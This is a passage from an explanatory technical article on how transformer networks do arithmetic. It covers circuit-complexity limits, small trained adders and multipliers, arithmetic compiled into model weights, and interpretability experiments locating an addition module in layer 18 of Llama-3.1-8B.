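The *depth* of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If each gate can take any number of inputs, longer numbers need more gates but no more successive steps, so this formula has the same depth for 300 digits as for three.

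A product also requires adding up many partial products, and for long numbers AND and OR gates can't do this at a fixed depth. *Majority* gates, which output true when more than half of their inputs are true, make it possible because they allow counting. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ consists of circuits with these gates, a fixed depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input. According to *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), this class contains addition of two numbers, addition of $n$ numbers and multiplication of two numbers.

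One forward pass of a transformer is in the same class, $\mathsf{TC}^0$, if the number of layers is fixed and the numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, as Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). This is only an upper limit on what a forward pass can do, so it doesn't establish that a transformer can add. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) builds on the result to study when a model can do without written steps.

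*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed width that can add any number of operands of any length. It groups neighbouring digits into blocks, adds up each block, and splits each sum into a part that stays and an overflow for the next block. The blocks are large enough for the overflow to fit into one of them, so adding it can only create a further carry of 0 or 1. The remaining problem is the same as adding two numbers.

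If the number of bits of precision is also fixed, the transformer is limited to the weaker class $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which lacks majority gates. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), such a transformer can't count once the input is long enough. The carry formula for two numbers needs only AND and OR, so this limit affects long products rather than ordinary sums.

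These results describe how depth grows with input length. They don't specify the constant, which could be two layers or forty, or guarantee that training will find suitable weights.

### A one-layer adder and where it fails

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) examined a one-layer transformer trained on problems such as "54321+77779=". Each digit was one token, and the network produced its answer from left to right. Training covered about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit problems, so the network could not have succeeded by memorising them.

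They found that the network calculates each answer digit separately, in the forward pass that outputs it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, its three attention heads supply information about three neighbouring columns:

- The main head supplies the column's own digit sum modulo 10, which has ten possible values.
- Another head supplies whether the next column to the right produces a carry, adds up to 9 or does neither.
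- The remaining head supplies whether the column beyond that produces a carry.

The MLP then only has to map 10×3×2=60 combinations to the right digit. Quirke and Barez tested the heads experimentally, but not this last step. Replacing the main head's output with its average raised the loss on carry-free problems from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

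This method covers two columns to the right of the digit it produces. It can handle 45+55=100, where the carry passes through one column that adds up to 9, but the network is unreliable on 445+555=1000, where the carry has to pass through two such columns. The pretrained single-digit models discussed earlier may have a similar limit.

A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer network and gives a typical error, in which it answered 0901 instead of 1001 for 555+446. This happens if each column includes a carry that the column to its right produces by itself, but not one that the column to its right passes on. So even the two-column method did not work consistently.

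They tried several ways to repair the network. Training it on more problems with long carry chains made it learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Using four or five heads in the single layer didn't help, and neither did adding extra tokens between the question and the answer. Two layers with two heads each were also not enough. The smallest network with a much lower loss had two layers with three heads each.

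In principle, one layer could be enough, given sufficient numerical precision. An attention head could weight each digit by its place value, and the MLP could compare the total with a set of thresholds. These experiments therefore show a limit on what training found in networks of this kind, and don't prove that one layer is too few.

### Adders with two or three layers

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks, most of them with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test problems, with operands of up to 13 digits. About 60% of the training problems came from rare, difficult cases.

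From the accurate networks they derived an exact way of adding from left to right. Each column first gets one of three labels: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it adds up to 9. The units column is never uncertain, because no carry can reach it. A simple rule then combines a column's label $X$ with the label $Y$ from its right:

$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(X,Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X=\mathrm{U}\\ X & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

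In 457+346 the tens are labelled U and the units are labelled 1, so the carry into the hundreds is 1. In 457+342 the tens are again labelled U but the units are labelled 0, so the carry is 0. The rule can combine the left columns first and leave the result uncertain until the last digits arrive, which suits a transformer because it receives the high digits first.

An automated search found components for every part of this procedure in all 27 accurate networks that could add. Quirke and colleagues ran more detailed causal tests on four of them. Patching in a state that reversed only the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depends on it. Each column's own carry was available early, but the networks resolved chains of carries later, around the point where they output the affected digit. Several heads delivered the same carry, so no single component was essential.

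They also tested whether the components they had identified were sufficient. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the others with their average outputs. The network retained 94% of its accuracy. When they kept a random selection of 48 components instead, it retained none. This is good evidence for the circuit in that network, although they ran the test with only one random seed per model.

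*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a clearer split between layers in two-layer networks where every position can attend to the whole input. The first layer mostly adds the digits within each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the MLP then adds it. The same arrangement appeared in some three-layer networks and in small networks that, like language models, cannot attend to later positions.

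The networks in both studies meet the earlier criterion for computation across layers, because one layer produces partial results that a later one depends on. But their weights are as specialised as those of the modular-addition network.

Some of Quirke and colleagues' networks also learned to subtract, reusing their addition components. In one case, the researchers copied 48 components from a trained adder into a larger network and continued training on both operations. Afterwards, addition used 42 of them, subtraction with a positive result used 40, and subtraction with a negative result used 29. The plus or minus sign in the prompt determined which result the network gave. In one network, replacing the state that distinguishes the operations turned a subtraction digit into the correct addition digit 96% of the time. Even a network with about 10 million weights can therefore share weights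 between tasks and select the procedure based on the prompt.

### Why ordinary training fails on four-digit products

Multiplication is harder to learn through training. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers, with all numbers written units digit first. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems and their answers, it got about 1% of whole answers right. About 81% of its individual digits were correct, so it had learned part of the task. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

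The same two-layer architecture reached 100% with *implicit chain-of-thought* training. The training examples initially included written intermediate steps, which for 12×34 are the partial products 48 and 360 and their running total 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then had to do the intermediate work in its hidden states.

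Bai and colleagues partially worked out how it does so. Heads in the first layer each read a pair of digits, such as $a_1$ and $b_1$. They do this at many positions in the text, and different positions store information about different pairs. Heads in the second layer then collect the pairs needed for the next digit. To output $c_2$, for instance, they read from a few earlier positions that store the pairs behind $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, along with those that determine the incoming carry.

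What a first-layer head writes is a weighted sum of two digit vectors, which can identify the digits but is not yet their product.

The network also places digits on circles, as in modular addition. Its final hidden state separates even from odd digits and arranges each group of five in a pentagon, so the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism. Six terms, including waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2, account for about 99% of the variation in that state across the digits.

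The column total with its incoming carry, $\hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1}$, determines both the column's answer digit and the carry into the next column. A linear probe recovered this total much more accurately from the successful network than from the one with ordinary training. Bai and colleagues also changed one operand digit at a time and measured the effect on each answer digit. The middle answer digits responded to the early operand digits in the successful network, as they should, but many of these effects were missing in the other network.

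They then used $\hat c_k$ to repair ordinary training. To the usual loss they added a penalty for errors in predicting $\hat c_k$ from two heads in the second layer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. With this change alone, the two-layer network reached 99%.

This is strong evidence that depth was not the obstacle. Two layers can do the task, and ten more did not help when the training stayed the same. Under ordinary training the network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, but its error on most middle digits stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled on a partial solution that lacked the necessary long-range connections. Both successful methods gave the network information about intermediate totals. Making the network much larger may also help,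 since Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights that levelled off at 95% accuracy.

### Separators between digits

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, greatly improved accuracy without supplying any intermediate results. They trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million weights on a million four-digit multiplications, with operands and answers written highest digit first. When the digits were directly next to each other, the network answered 1% of test problems correctly. With a space token between digits, three networks reached 89%, 80% and 78%.

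A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. In the spaced format, the position that predicts an answer digit holds a space, so its vector doesn't also have to represent a digit. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that this is why separators help. But the spaces also give the network more positions to compute at and may make the columns easier to align. The experiments don't separate these effects. The result for the compact format comes from a single run, although it agrees with the failure Bai and colleagues found in a different set-up.

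The spaced networks learned the outer digits first and the middle digits last. The researchers looked for the incoming carry in the most accurate network. At the space before the thousands digit, the hidden states after the fourth layer formed a ring, ordered by the size of the carry from 0 to 30. After the sixth and last layer, the states were grouped by the digit the network was about to output.

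To test whether the network uses this state, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems with the same or nearly the same column total $s_3$ but different carries into the thousands column, for example 5 and 10. They copied the vector at the space from one problem into the other. If the network uses the carry held there, the output should change to $(s_3+5) \bmod 10$. The share of cases in which it did depended on the layer after which they made the change:

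| Patch after layer | Digit follows the copied carry |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | at most 11%, at any position |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 84% |

A patch after the sixth layer is uninformative, as is any patch just before the output. But the results after layers 3 to 5 show that the network relies on this state, because later layers could still have read the carry from elsewhere.

Because the paired problems share the same column total, a patch might transfer that total with the carry already added, rather than the carry alone. The ring fits the carry better, but that evidence is only correlational. To separate the two possibilities, the researchers would need pairs whose column totals end in different digits.

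The results differed for other columns. For the tens digit and the highest digit, a patch after the second layer was about as effective as a later one. For the ten-thousands digit, a patch at its own space had no effect until after the fifth layer. In the third and fourth layers, the patch that had an effect was at the space before the next higher digit, which the network outputs earlier and computes with the same carry. The carry therefore seems to form there first and then move to the space where the network needs it next.

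Most of the remaining errors missed the correct digit by exactly 1. Either a carry that is off by 1 or a small error in the angle of the digit's own circular code would cause this.

Bai and colleagues needed only two layers for multiplication, while the network Satariyan and colleagues studied builds up the middle carries over five. Digit order may be one reason for the difference. A network that writes the units first can draw on positions where it has already processed the lower columns, whereas one that writes the highest digit first must account for carries from columns it has not yet written. Neither study compared the two orders directly. Satariyan and colleagues also tested only one depth, so the task may need fewer than six layers.

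### Arithmetic written into weights without training

Researchers can also set a network's weights directly, so they know which algorithm it contains and can count the layers it takes. An early example is Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, which compiles programs into network weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match those of attention and MLPs. Tracr was built to give interpretability researchers networks with a known mechanism on which to test their methods.

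Tracr's rule for assigning operations to layers often gives a network more layers than the program needs, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Tracr also builds its transformers from scratch, so they can only run the program.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, describes a way to write exact arithmetic into existing language models. Sah added circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two open models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuits accept operands of up to six digits, but they give no output when a product would be too large, which rules out multiplying two four-digit numbers.

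The circuit occupies extra dimensions that Sah appends to the residual stream, so the model's own features stay where they were. In Granite, which has 40 layers, the work falls into stages:

- Layers 0 to 10 read the operands. Granite's tokens hold one to three digits, and the circuit has to deal with 51 ways of splitting up a number.
- Layers 11 to 29 do the arithmetic.
- Layers 30 to 39 turn the result back into tokens of the kind that Granite normally uses.

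The arithmetic alone therefore takes 19 layers. One reason is normalisation, which the earlier equations left out. Before each stage, the host model rescales the whole vector by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold. The circuit must repeatedly test whether a sum has reached 10, but the value that represents 10 changes with the rescaling. Sah proves that one MLP of the type used in these models can't perform this test cleanly at every scale, so his circuits use two successive layers for it.

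The number of layers hardly depends on the number of digits. An automated version of his compiler used 39 layers of Granite for four-, six- and eight-digit arithmetic. Designs for 9, 12 and 18 digits used between 32 and 44 layers, while the number of added dimensions rose from about 2,200 to 7,000. This matches the theory of constant-depth circuits, which predicts that longer numbers make the circuit wider but not much deeper.

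Sah compared the models before and after the change:

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions added to the original 2,560 | 1,140 | 2,555 |
| Non-zero weights added | 1.33 million | 2.39 million |
| Arithmetic answers correct, before | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Arithmetic answers correct, after | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Correct while the circuit controls the output | 99.17% | 100% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K), before | 73.16% | 75.59% |
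| School mathematics problems (GSM8K), after | 74.15% | 76.35% |
| Memory on the graphics processor, before | 6.83 GiB | 7.94 GiB |
| Memory on the graphics processor, after | 7.89 GiB | 10.65 GiB |

The arithmetic figures come from 1,200 problems with operands of one to six digits. Granite's circuit made a few errors because the usual 16-bit number format rounds some intermediate values. It made no errors on the test when run in 32-bit format. The full answers are slightly less accurate because the language model resumes generating text after the circuit's last digit and sometimes continues the number, for example with a decimal part.

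The memory figures assume that the computer stores only the circuit's non-zero weights. With ordinary full matrices, Granite's memory use would roughly double to 13.55 GiB. On a wider set of reasoning and reading tests, both models scored about the same as before. The circuits stayed inactive on all of the more than 11,000 test inputs outside their task.

For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples, and they reached accuracies of 42.2% and 61.7%. But the Qwen model scored 73.7% on the same test without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made it worse. This baseline was evidently weak and is little evidence of how well training could do.

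An earlier version of the circuit did harm Granite's other abilities. It wrote its results one digit per token, whereas Granite normally uses tokens of up to three digits. On 60 school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 68.33% to 36.67%. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite got wrong only with this circuit, the circuit's arithmetic was correct, but the model misread the unfamiliar tokens when it continued its solution. An exact circuit is therefore useful to a language model only if it writes its result in the model's usual format.

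Sah designed these circuits himself and kept them separate from the features the models had learned, so they show what weights of this kind can hold but are not evidence that pretrained models add in the same way.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, compiled a different kind of calculation into Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained a small story generator that uses only limited integer sums and yes-or-no thresholds, then added it as 40 extra layers in front of the model's own 24. Each of its hidden layers fits into a single MLP stage because the sums stay within a range that the 16-bit format can represent exactly. In tests of 300 characters, the compiled version produced the same text as a separate integer implementation. The host model barely changed, with 15 of 16 test continuations identical to the original. The resulting file is 18.1 GB, although the host has only 0.8 billion weights.

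They also built a version for the larger Qwen3.5-4B, with a residual stream about twice as wide. Its story generator was trained longer and has slightly fewer non-zero weights but is otherwise the same design, and it takes up 16 layers instead of 40. The number of layers a compiled calculation occupies thus depends heavily on the host model and on how the compiler arranges the work.

An alternative to direct compilation is to compile a general processor and let it run a program. Chawla and Dhiman compare their system with QwenPU, a processor written into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B that runs another small story generator. QwenPU needs about 25,000 forward passes to produce one character, while their own system needs one, but QwenPU can run any program that fits into its memory. Its weights are as fixed as those of the directly compiled generator, but it carries out the procedure over thousands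 of tokens.

Even weights that serve a single purpose can need several layers. The modular-addition network did its one task with one layer, but the accurate multi-digit adders had at least two, the successful multipliers had two or six, and Sah's circuits take up most of their hosts' depth. Some of those layers come from the choice of training method, host or compiler, so none of these counts is a minimum for arithmetic.

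## The addition module in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B

Sah chose which layers of Granite would do the arithmetic, but Llama-3.1-8B learned to add from its training text, so researchers have to find where it does this. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to a single MLP in layer 18. Their study is the strongest evidence so far that a pretrained model performs an arithmetic step in one place.

They compared plain sums with questions about months, weekdays and hours, using offsets of up to two full cycles:

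| Task | Example | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6+8= | 10,000 | 97.2% |
| Months | What month is six months after August? | 288 | 65.3% |
| Weekdays | What day is three days after Friday? | 98 | 71.4% |
| Hours | It is now 13:00. What time will it be in four hours? | 1,152 | 70.8% |

The calendar and clock questions resemble the task of the small modular-addition network, with a modulus of 12, 7 or 24. Llama answered every months question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it fell in a later one. Earlier research had found that Llama arranges months and weekdays on circles, but if it answered by moving round the circle of months, a step from December to January should be no harder than any other.

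### How the two numbers come together

Feucht and colleagues number Llama's layers from 0 to 31, so 18 layers come before layer 18 and 13 come after it. For "six months after August", the model has to bring "six" and "August" to the last position.

To find out when the offset and the starting day reach the last position, the researchers first patched the whole residual stream at one position. In one weekday example, they took the last position's state at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" and put it into "five days after Thursday". In 81% of such pairs, Llama gave the answer that combines the new offset with the old starting day, here "Saturday". So at layer 15 the offset had reached the last position, but the starting day had not. Changing the day at its own position had no effect after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that attention copies it to the last position around then. After layer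 18, replacing the last position's state changed the whole answer. The order was the same for months and hours.

Just before the layer-18 MLP, both numbers are in the same vector, so replacing the whole vector can't separate them. Feucht and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search to look for a small subspace that controls each quantity. They trained it on prompts that Llama answers correctly and tested it on pairs they had held back. The best subspaces, with 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other tasks, had these interchange accuracies:

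| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 points after the MLP. For the three cyclic tasks, this is close to the ideal pattern for a one-layer computation, in which the operands are separate before the MLP and the result is present after it.

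The evidence for a clean single step is weaker for plain addition, such as "6+8=", than for "six months after August". The result of plain addition is easy to control after the MLP, but the operands are only partly separable before it. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two inputs are more "fused" here, which might mean that earlier layers have already begun to combine them. It might also reflect how the operands are stored. Both are ordinary numbers and their order doesn't matter, so attention could add them into the same directions, as in the Pizza network, and no subspace would then hold one of them alone. The interchange accuracies are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

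### Fourteen becomes February

The similar results across tasks suggested that Llama might answer questions about months by ordinary addition, with August as 8. If so, when the model is asked for the month six months after August, the state after layer 18 should represent 14, which later layers would convert to February.

To test this, Feucht and colleagues patched the contents of the result subspace from "6+8=" into a months prompt. Llama should then answer "February", because 14 is two more than 12. For months, the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers equivalent questions correctly without patching. The patch succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks.

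They also patched in the opposite direction, from questions about months into plain sums. The state from "six months after August" should make Llama output 14. Llama gave the predicted number, or a number exactly 100 higher (such as 114), in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. The patched state also distinguished 9 from 21, although both mean September. So at this depth, Llama has added the numbers but has not yet taken the remainder.

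These patches also help explain why Llama makes mistakes when the answer falls in a later year. When the researchers patched from month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. For many of these questions, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Probes for circles of months and weekdays support the same conclusion. Feucht and colleagues found such a circle at the position of the starting month or day throughout the network. They could not reliably find one for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had become controllable.

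The results for weekdays are less consistent. Patching from a weekday question into a plain sum gave results that fit only if Monday counts as 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers suspect that weekdays lack a standard numbering in text, and they don't claim to understand how Llama numbers them. They are more confident that weekday questions use the same neurons as the other tasks, because removing those neurons also impairs performance on weekday questions.

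### Adding 6 and 8 on six circles

Layer 18 represents the sum with Fourier features, as the small modular network does, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than the cycle in the question. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to recover the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The features appeared from about layer 15. They concentrated on periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and used the same probes to find circles with these periods in the months, weekdays and hours tasks.

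*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, uses 6+8 to explain the method. Each circle records only the remainder after dividing by its own period, so the module can add on all the circles in parallel. The table gives each remainder and, in brackets, its angle on the circle.

| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) |
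| 5 | 1 (72°) | 3 (216°) | 4 (288°) |
| 10 | 6 (216°) | 8 (288°) | 4 (144°) |
| 20 | 6 (108°) | 8 (144°) | 14 (252°) |
| 50 | 6 (43.2°) | 8 (57.6°) | 14 (100.8°) |
| 100 | 6 (21.6°) | 8 (28.8°) | 14 (50.4°) |

In every row, the first two angles add up to the third, minus 360° where necessary. For example, on the circle of period 10, 216° and 288° add up to 504°, which is the same position as 144°. No carry from units to tens appears as a separate step. The circle of period 10 gives the units digit of 14, and the circles with longer periods help determine the tens digit.

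The circle of period 100 alone could identify every number from 0 to 99, but it places 14 only 3.6° from 13 and 15. The circle of period 2 places 14 opposite both. Suppose each circle added a cosine of equal strength to each candidate answer's score, as in the small network. Without the circle of period 2, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours 4.06 each. With it, the scores would be 6 and 3.06, making the margin about three times as large.

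Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in layer 18 that track whether the sum is odd or even. When they set only these two to zero at the last position, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, as one would expect from this calculation.

The circles could also explain the answers that are 100 too high. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues point out that these questions about months, weekdays and hours never require a hundreds digit, so the patched state may contain no information about it. But Llama also gets most plain sums up to 200 right, so it must store something about the hundreds outside these six circles.

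### Twenty-eight neurons

Llama's MLPs differ from the basic kind in that each neuron reads the residual stream twice and multiplies the two readings. Neuron $i$ has three weight vectors, called *gate* ($g_i$), *up* ($u_i$) and *down* ($d_i$). It adds

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)\,d_i$$

to the residual stream, where $h$ is the MLP's input. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

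A neuron of this type can directly carry out the multiplication that adding on a circle requires. If the gate reads the cosine of one operand's angle $x$ and the up vector reads the cosine of the other's angle $y$, their product is

$$\cos x\cos y = \tfrac12\cos(x+y)+\tfrac12\cos(x-y).$$

The first term depends on the sum, which the module needs, while the second depends on the difference. Another neuron can compute $\sin x\sin y$, and subtracting it removes the second term. This is idealised, because SiLU distorts the gate's reading, but it shows why the multiplication is useful.

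Feucht and colleagues identified the neurons responsible by measuring how much of each neuron's down vector lies in the subspace that controls the result. They chose a threshold by eye and found 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer's MLP. They also found 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the hours neurons were also among the 28 addition neurons.

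The neurons form groups, one for each period. Neurons in a group become active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and they write to the circle with the same period. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons also split the inputs between their gate and up vectors, as in the idealised case, while the others use both vectors to read both inputs. For example, one period-5 neuron has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and an up reading that responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5.

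The neurons compute the sum together. For "four hours after 18:00", each neuron of period 5 contributes an arrow on the circle of period 5, and the arrows together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Neurons with other periods do the same on their own circles. For plain addition, every neuron mixes the two inputs, which is consistent with the difficulty of separating the operands in that task. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that the split helps, and they did not derive the module's output from its weights as completely as Nanda and colleagues did for their small network.

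*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) provides a partial check on the choice of neurons. It uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer, without searching for a subspace first. Its 40 highest-ranked neurons for each task included 17 of the 28 chosen for addition, 20 of the 26 for hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. The two methods agree well on weekdays and months, but less well on plain addition.

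### What the ablations establish

Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons by setting them to zero, reversing their signs, or setting all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task and offset | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
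| Months, 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Months, 13–24 | 65% | 71% | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| Weekdays, 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Weekdays, 8–14 | 68% | 58% | 29% | 17% | 14% |
| Hours, within one day | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Hours, over one day | 69% | 52% | 30% | 12% | 4% |

In problems about months, the 28 neurons can replace the whole MLP with almost no loss, and for longer offsets Llama does slightly better without the other neurons. The losses are larger in problems about hours. In plain addition, most of the extra errors come from sums in which both numbers are large, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

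With the 28 neurons set to zero, Llama still does much better than guessing, most clearly on hours within one day, where it gets 51% right. Some information about the sum must therefore reach the output through other neurons in layer 18 or through other layers. Reversing the signs of the 28 neurons lowers accuracy more than removing them because they then push the output towards wrong answers, which the rest of the network must counteract.

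The neurons also matter when the question is worded differently. On questions about when a pregnant woman would give birth, Llama's accuracy was only 19% before any neurons were removed. It fell to 13% without the 28 neurons and rose to 27% when those were the only neurons kept in the MLP. This suggests that the wording affects how well the rest of the network works with the module.

All these tests left the other layers intact, so they don't show that 28 neurons are enough to add.

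*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a more demanding test, which restricts several late-layer MLPs at once. The test keeps neurons that respond to arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems alike, and replaces the activations of the other neurons in those MLPs with averages. Addition and subtraction needed roughly 100 to 500 of the shared neurons per layer to come close to normal performance. The larger number doesn't contradict the 28, because this test also covers whatever the late layers do to prepare an answer, which Feucht and colleagues left to intact layers.

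### Steering the sum

If layer 18 passes on its result as positions on circles, changing those positions should change the answer. Feucht and colleagues tried this with the probes they had trained on plain sums. For each period $T$, the probes give the state's current cosine and sine coordinates, $\hat c$ and $\hat s$, whose distance from the centre is $r_T$. To make the state represent a new sum $n'$, the researchers replaced them as follows:

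$$(\hat c,\hat s)\;\rightarrow\;\alpha\, r_T\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right).$$

With $\alpha=1$, this only rotates the state to the new position. Larger values also move it further from the centre. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June.

Averaged over all prompts, the answers followed the target in every task, including those on which the researchers had not trained the probes. This is much better evidence than the circles alone. But steering required $\alpha=10$, ten times the natural size. The results also varied by prompt, with steering mostly working for "seven months after January" and largely failing for "three months after January".

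A change this large may force an answer that the circles would not determine at their normal strength. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the features may not fully override what later layers compute. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason.

Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, repeated the steering in an independent replication that has not been peer-reviewed. With $\alpha=5$ instead of 10, the share of answers that followed the target rose from 45% to 65% for weekdays and from 66% to 79% for months. Above 10 the results got worse, and at 20 they were close to chance on both tasks. The method therefore needs less steering than the published value of 10, although five times the natural size is still a large change.

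Yudin also replaced the whole state at layer 18 with averages of states that Llama produces when it correctly answers Monday, Tuesday and so on. Moving along a curve through these averages from Monday to Friday made the output pass through the days in order. The midpoint of a straight line between the Monday and Friday averages gave Sunday. The method avoids exaggerated states, but it replaces the whole vector, so it can't show that the six circles alone determine the day.

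### Copies in later layers

Using his own code, Yudin found the same six periods at layer 18, with probes of similar quality. To test whether those circles carry the whole sum, he removed all twelve probe directions, a sine and a cosine for each period, from the layer-18 state. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 67% on weekdays, from 66% to 62% on months and from 92% to 86% on addition.

Yudin trained new probes on what remained and recovered more Fourier features of similar quality for another two rounds. His probes could still find the sum until he had removed about 36 directions. He describes the additional directions as copies of the original features. They may also be parts of one signal that covers more directions than a single set of probes can capture, because a probe only needs to find one good direction for reading a quantity, not every direction that contains it. In either case, the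 six pairs of directions don't fully describe the module's output.

For the next experiment, Yudin trained fresh probes at each layer from 15 to 22 and removed their directions in one layer at a time. On weekday questions, where guessing gives 14%, he obtained these results:

| Directions removed | Weekday accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 12 at layer 18, from probes trained on addition | 67% |
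| 12 at layer 18, 19 or 20, from that layer's fresh probes | about 25% |
| 12 at layer 21, from its fresh probes | about 37% |
| 12 at layer 22, from its fresh probes | about 48% |
| 12 at each of layers 15 to 22, removed together | 29% |

Removing the directions from layer 15, 16 or 17 alone had almost no effect, and none of the single-layer removals reduced accuracy on questions about capital cities. The damage is therefore specific to counting and starts at the layer where Feucht and colleagues located the addition.

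Two of these results conflict. Removing twelve Fourier directions from layer 18 causes a drop of 2 points in one experiment and over 40 in the other. Yudin doesn't explain the difference or say what the fresh probes were trained on. If he trained them on weekday questions, they could have found directions that hold the weekday answer more directly than those found by the addition probes, but this is a guess. His baseline for months also varies, from 66% in one ablation to 83% in another. Yudin has published notebooks and summary data that may allow others to resolve these discrepancies. Until someone does, the larger drop is weak evidence about the circles that Feucht and colleagues found.

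Layers 18 to 22 seem to carry mostly the same signal, although Yudin interprets the results for these layers as evidence of at least five near-independent copies of the counting circuit. If layer 19 held an independent copy, damage to layer 18 should do little harm, but accuracy fell to about 25%. Removing the directions from all eight layers together also did no more damage than removing them from layer 18 alone. The residual stream carries layer 18's output to later layers, so Yudin may have interrupted one signal at several points. The smaller effect at layers 21 and 22 would then mean that the model has already begun to turn the sum into a weekday by that point.

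There is better evidence for some kind of second route. After the joint removal, accuracy on weekdays was still twice chance, and accuracy on months was 44%, compared with 8% by chance. Ablating the 28 neurons also left Llama well above chance. Neither experiment shows whether the remaining ability comes from other layers, from other neurons in layer 18, or from a representation that linear probes can't read.

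Yudin also steered layers 18 to 22 at the same time, using $\alpha=10$ in each. The share of answers that followed the target fell from 44% to 6% for weekdays and from 60% to 0% for months, although steering all five layers might be expected to help if each had its own copy to update. Yudin attributes the drop to the size of the combined change, which takes the state far outside anything the model encountered in training. The experiment therefore can't show whether the copies are independent.

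### What Llama did not learn

The module works across several everyday tasks, but it does not handle modular arithmetic in general. Yudin had earlier trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, and he tested whether Llama could do the same kind of problem. Dividing 3 by 5 modulo 7, for example, means finding the number that, when multiplied by 5, leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7, which is 2. Llama solved every problem modulo 3, but only 56% modulo 5 and 3% modulo 97.

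When Feucht and colleagues explicitly asked Llama for sums modulo various numbers, including 7, 12 and 24, its accuracy was low for most of them. It did better on questions about weekdays, months and hours over the same range of sums. So being able to compute a sum in layer 18 doesn't help much unless later layers have also learned to use the result.

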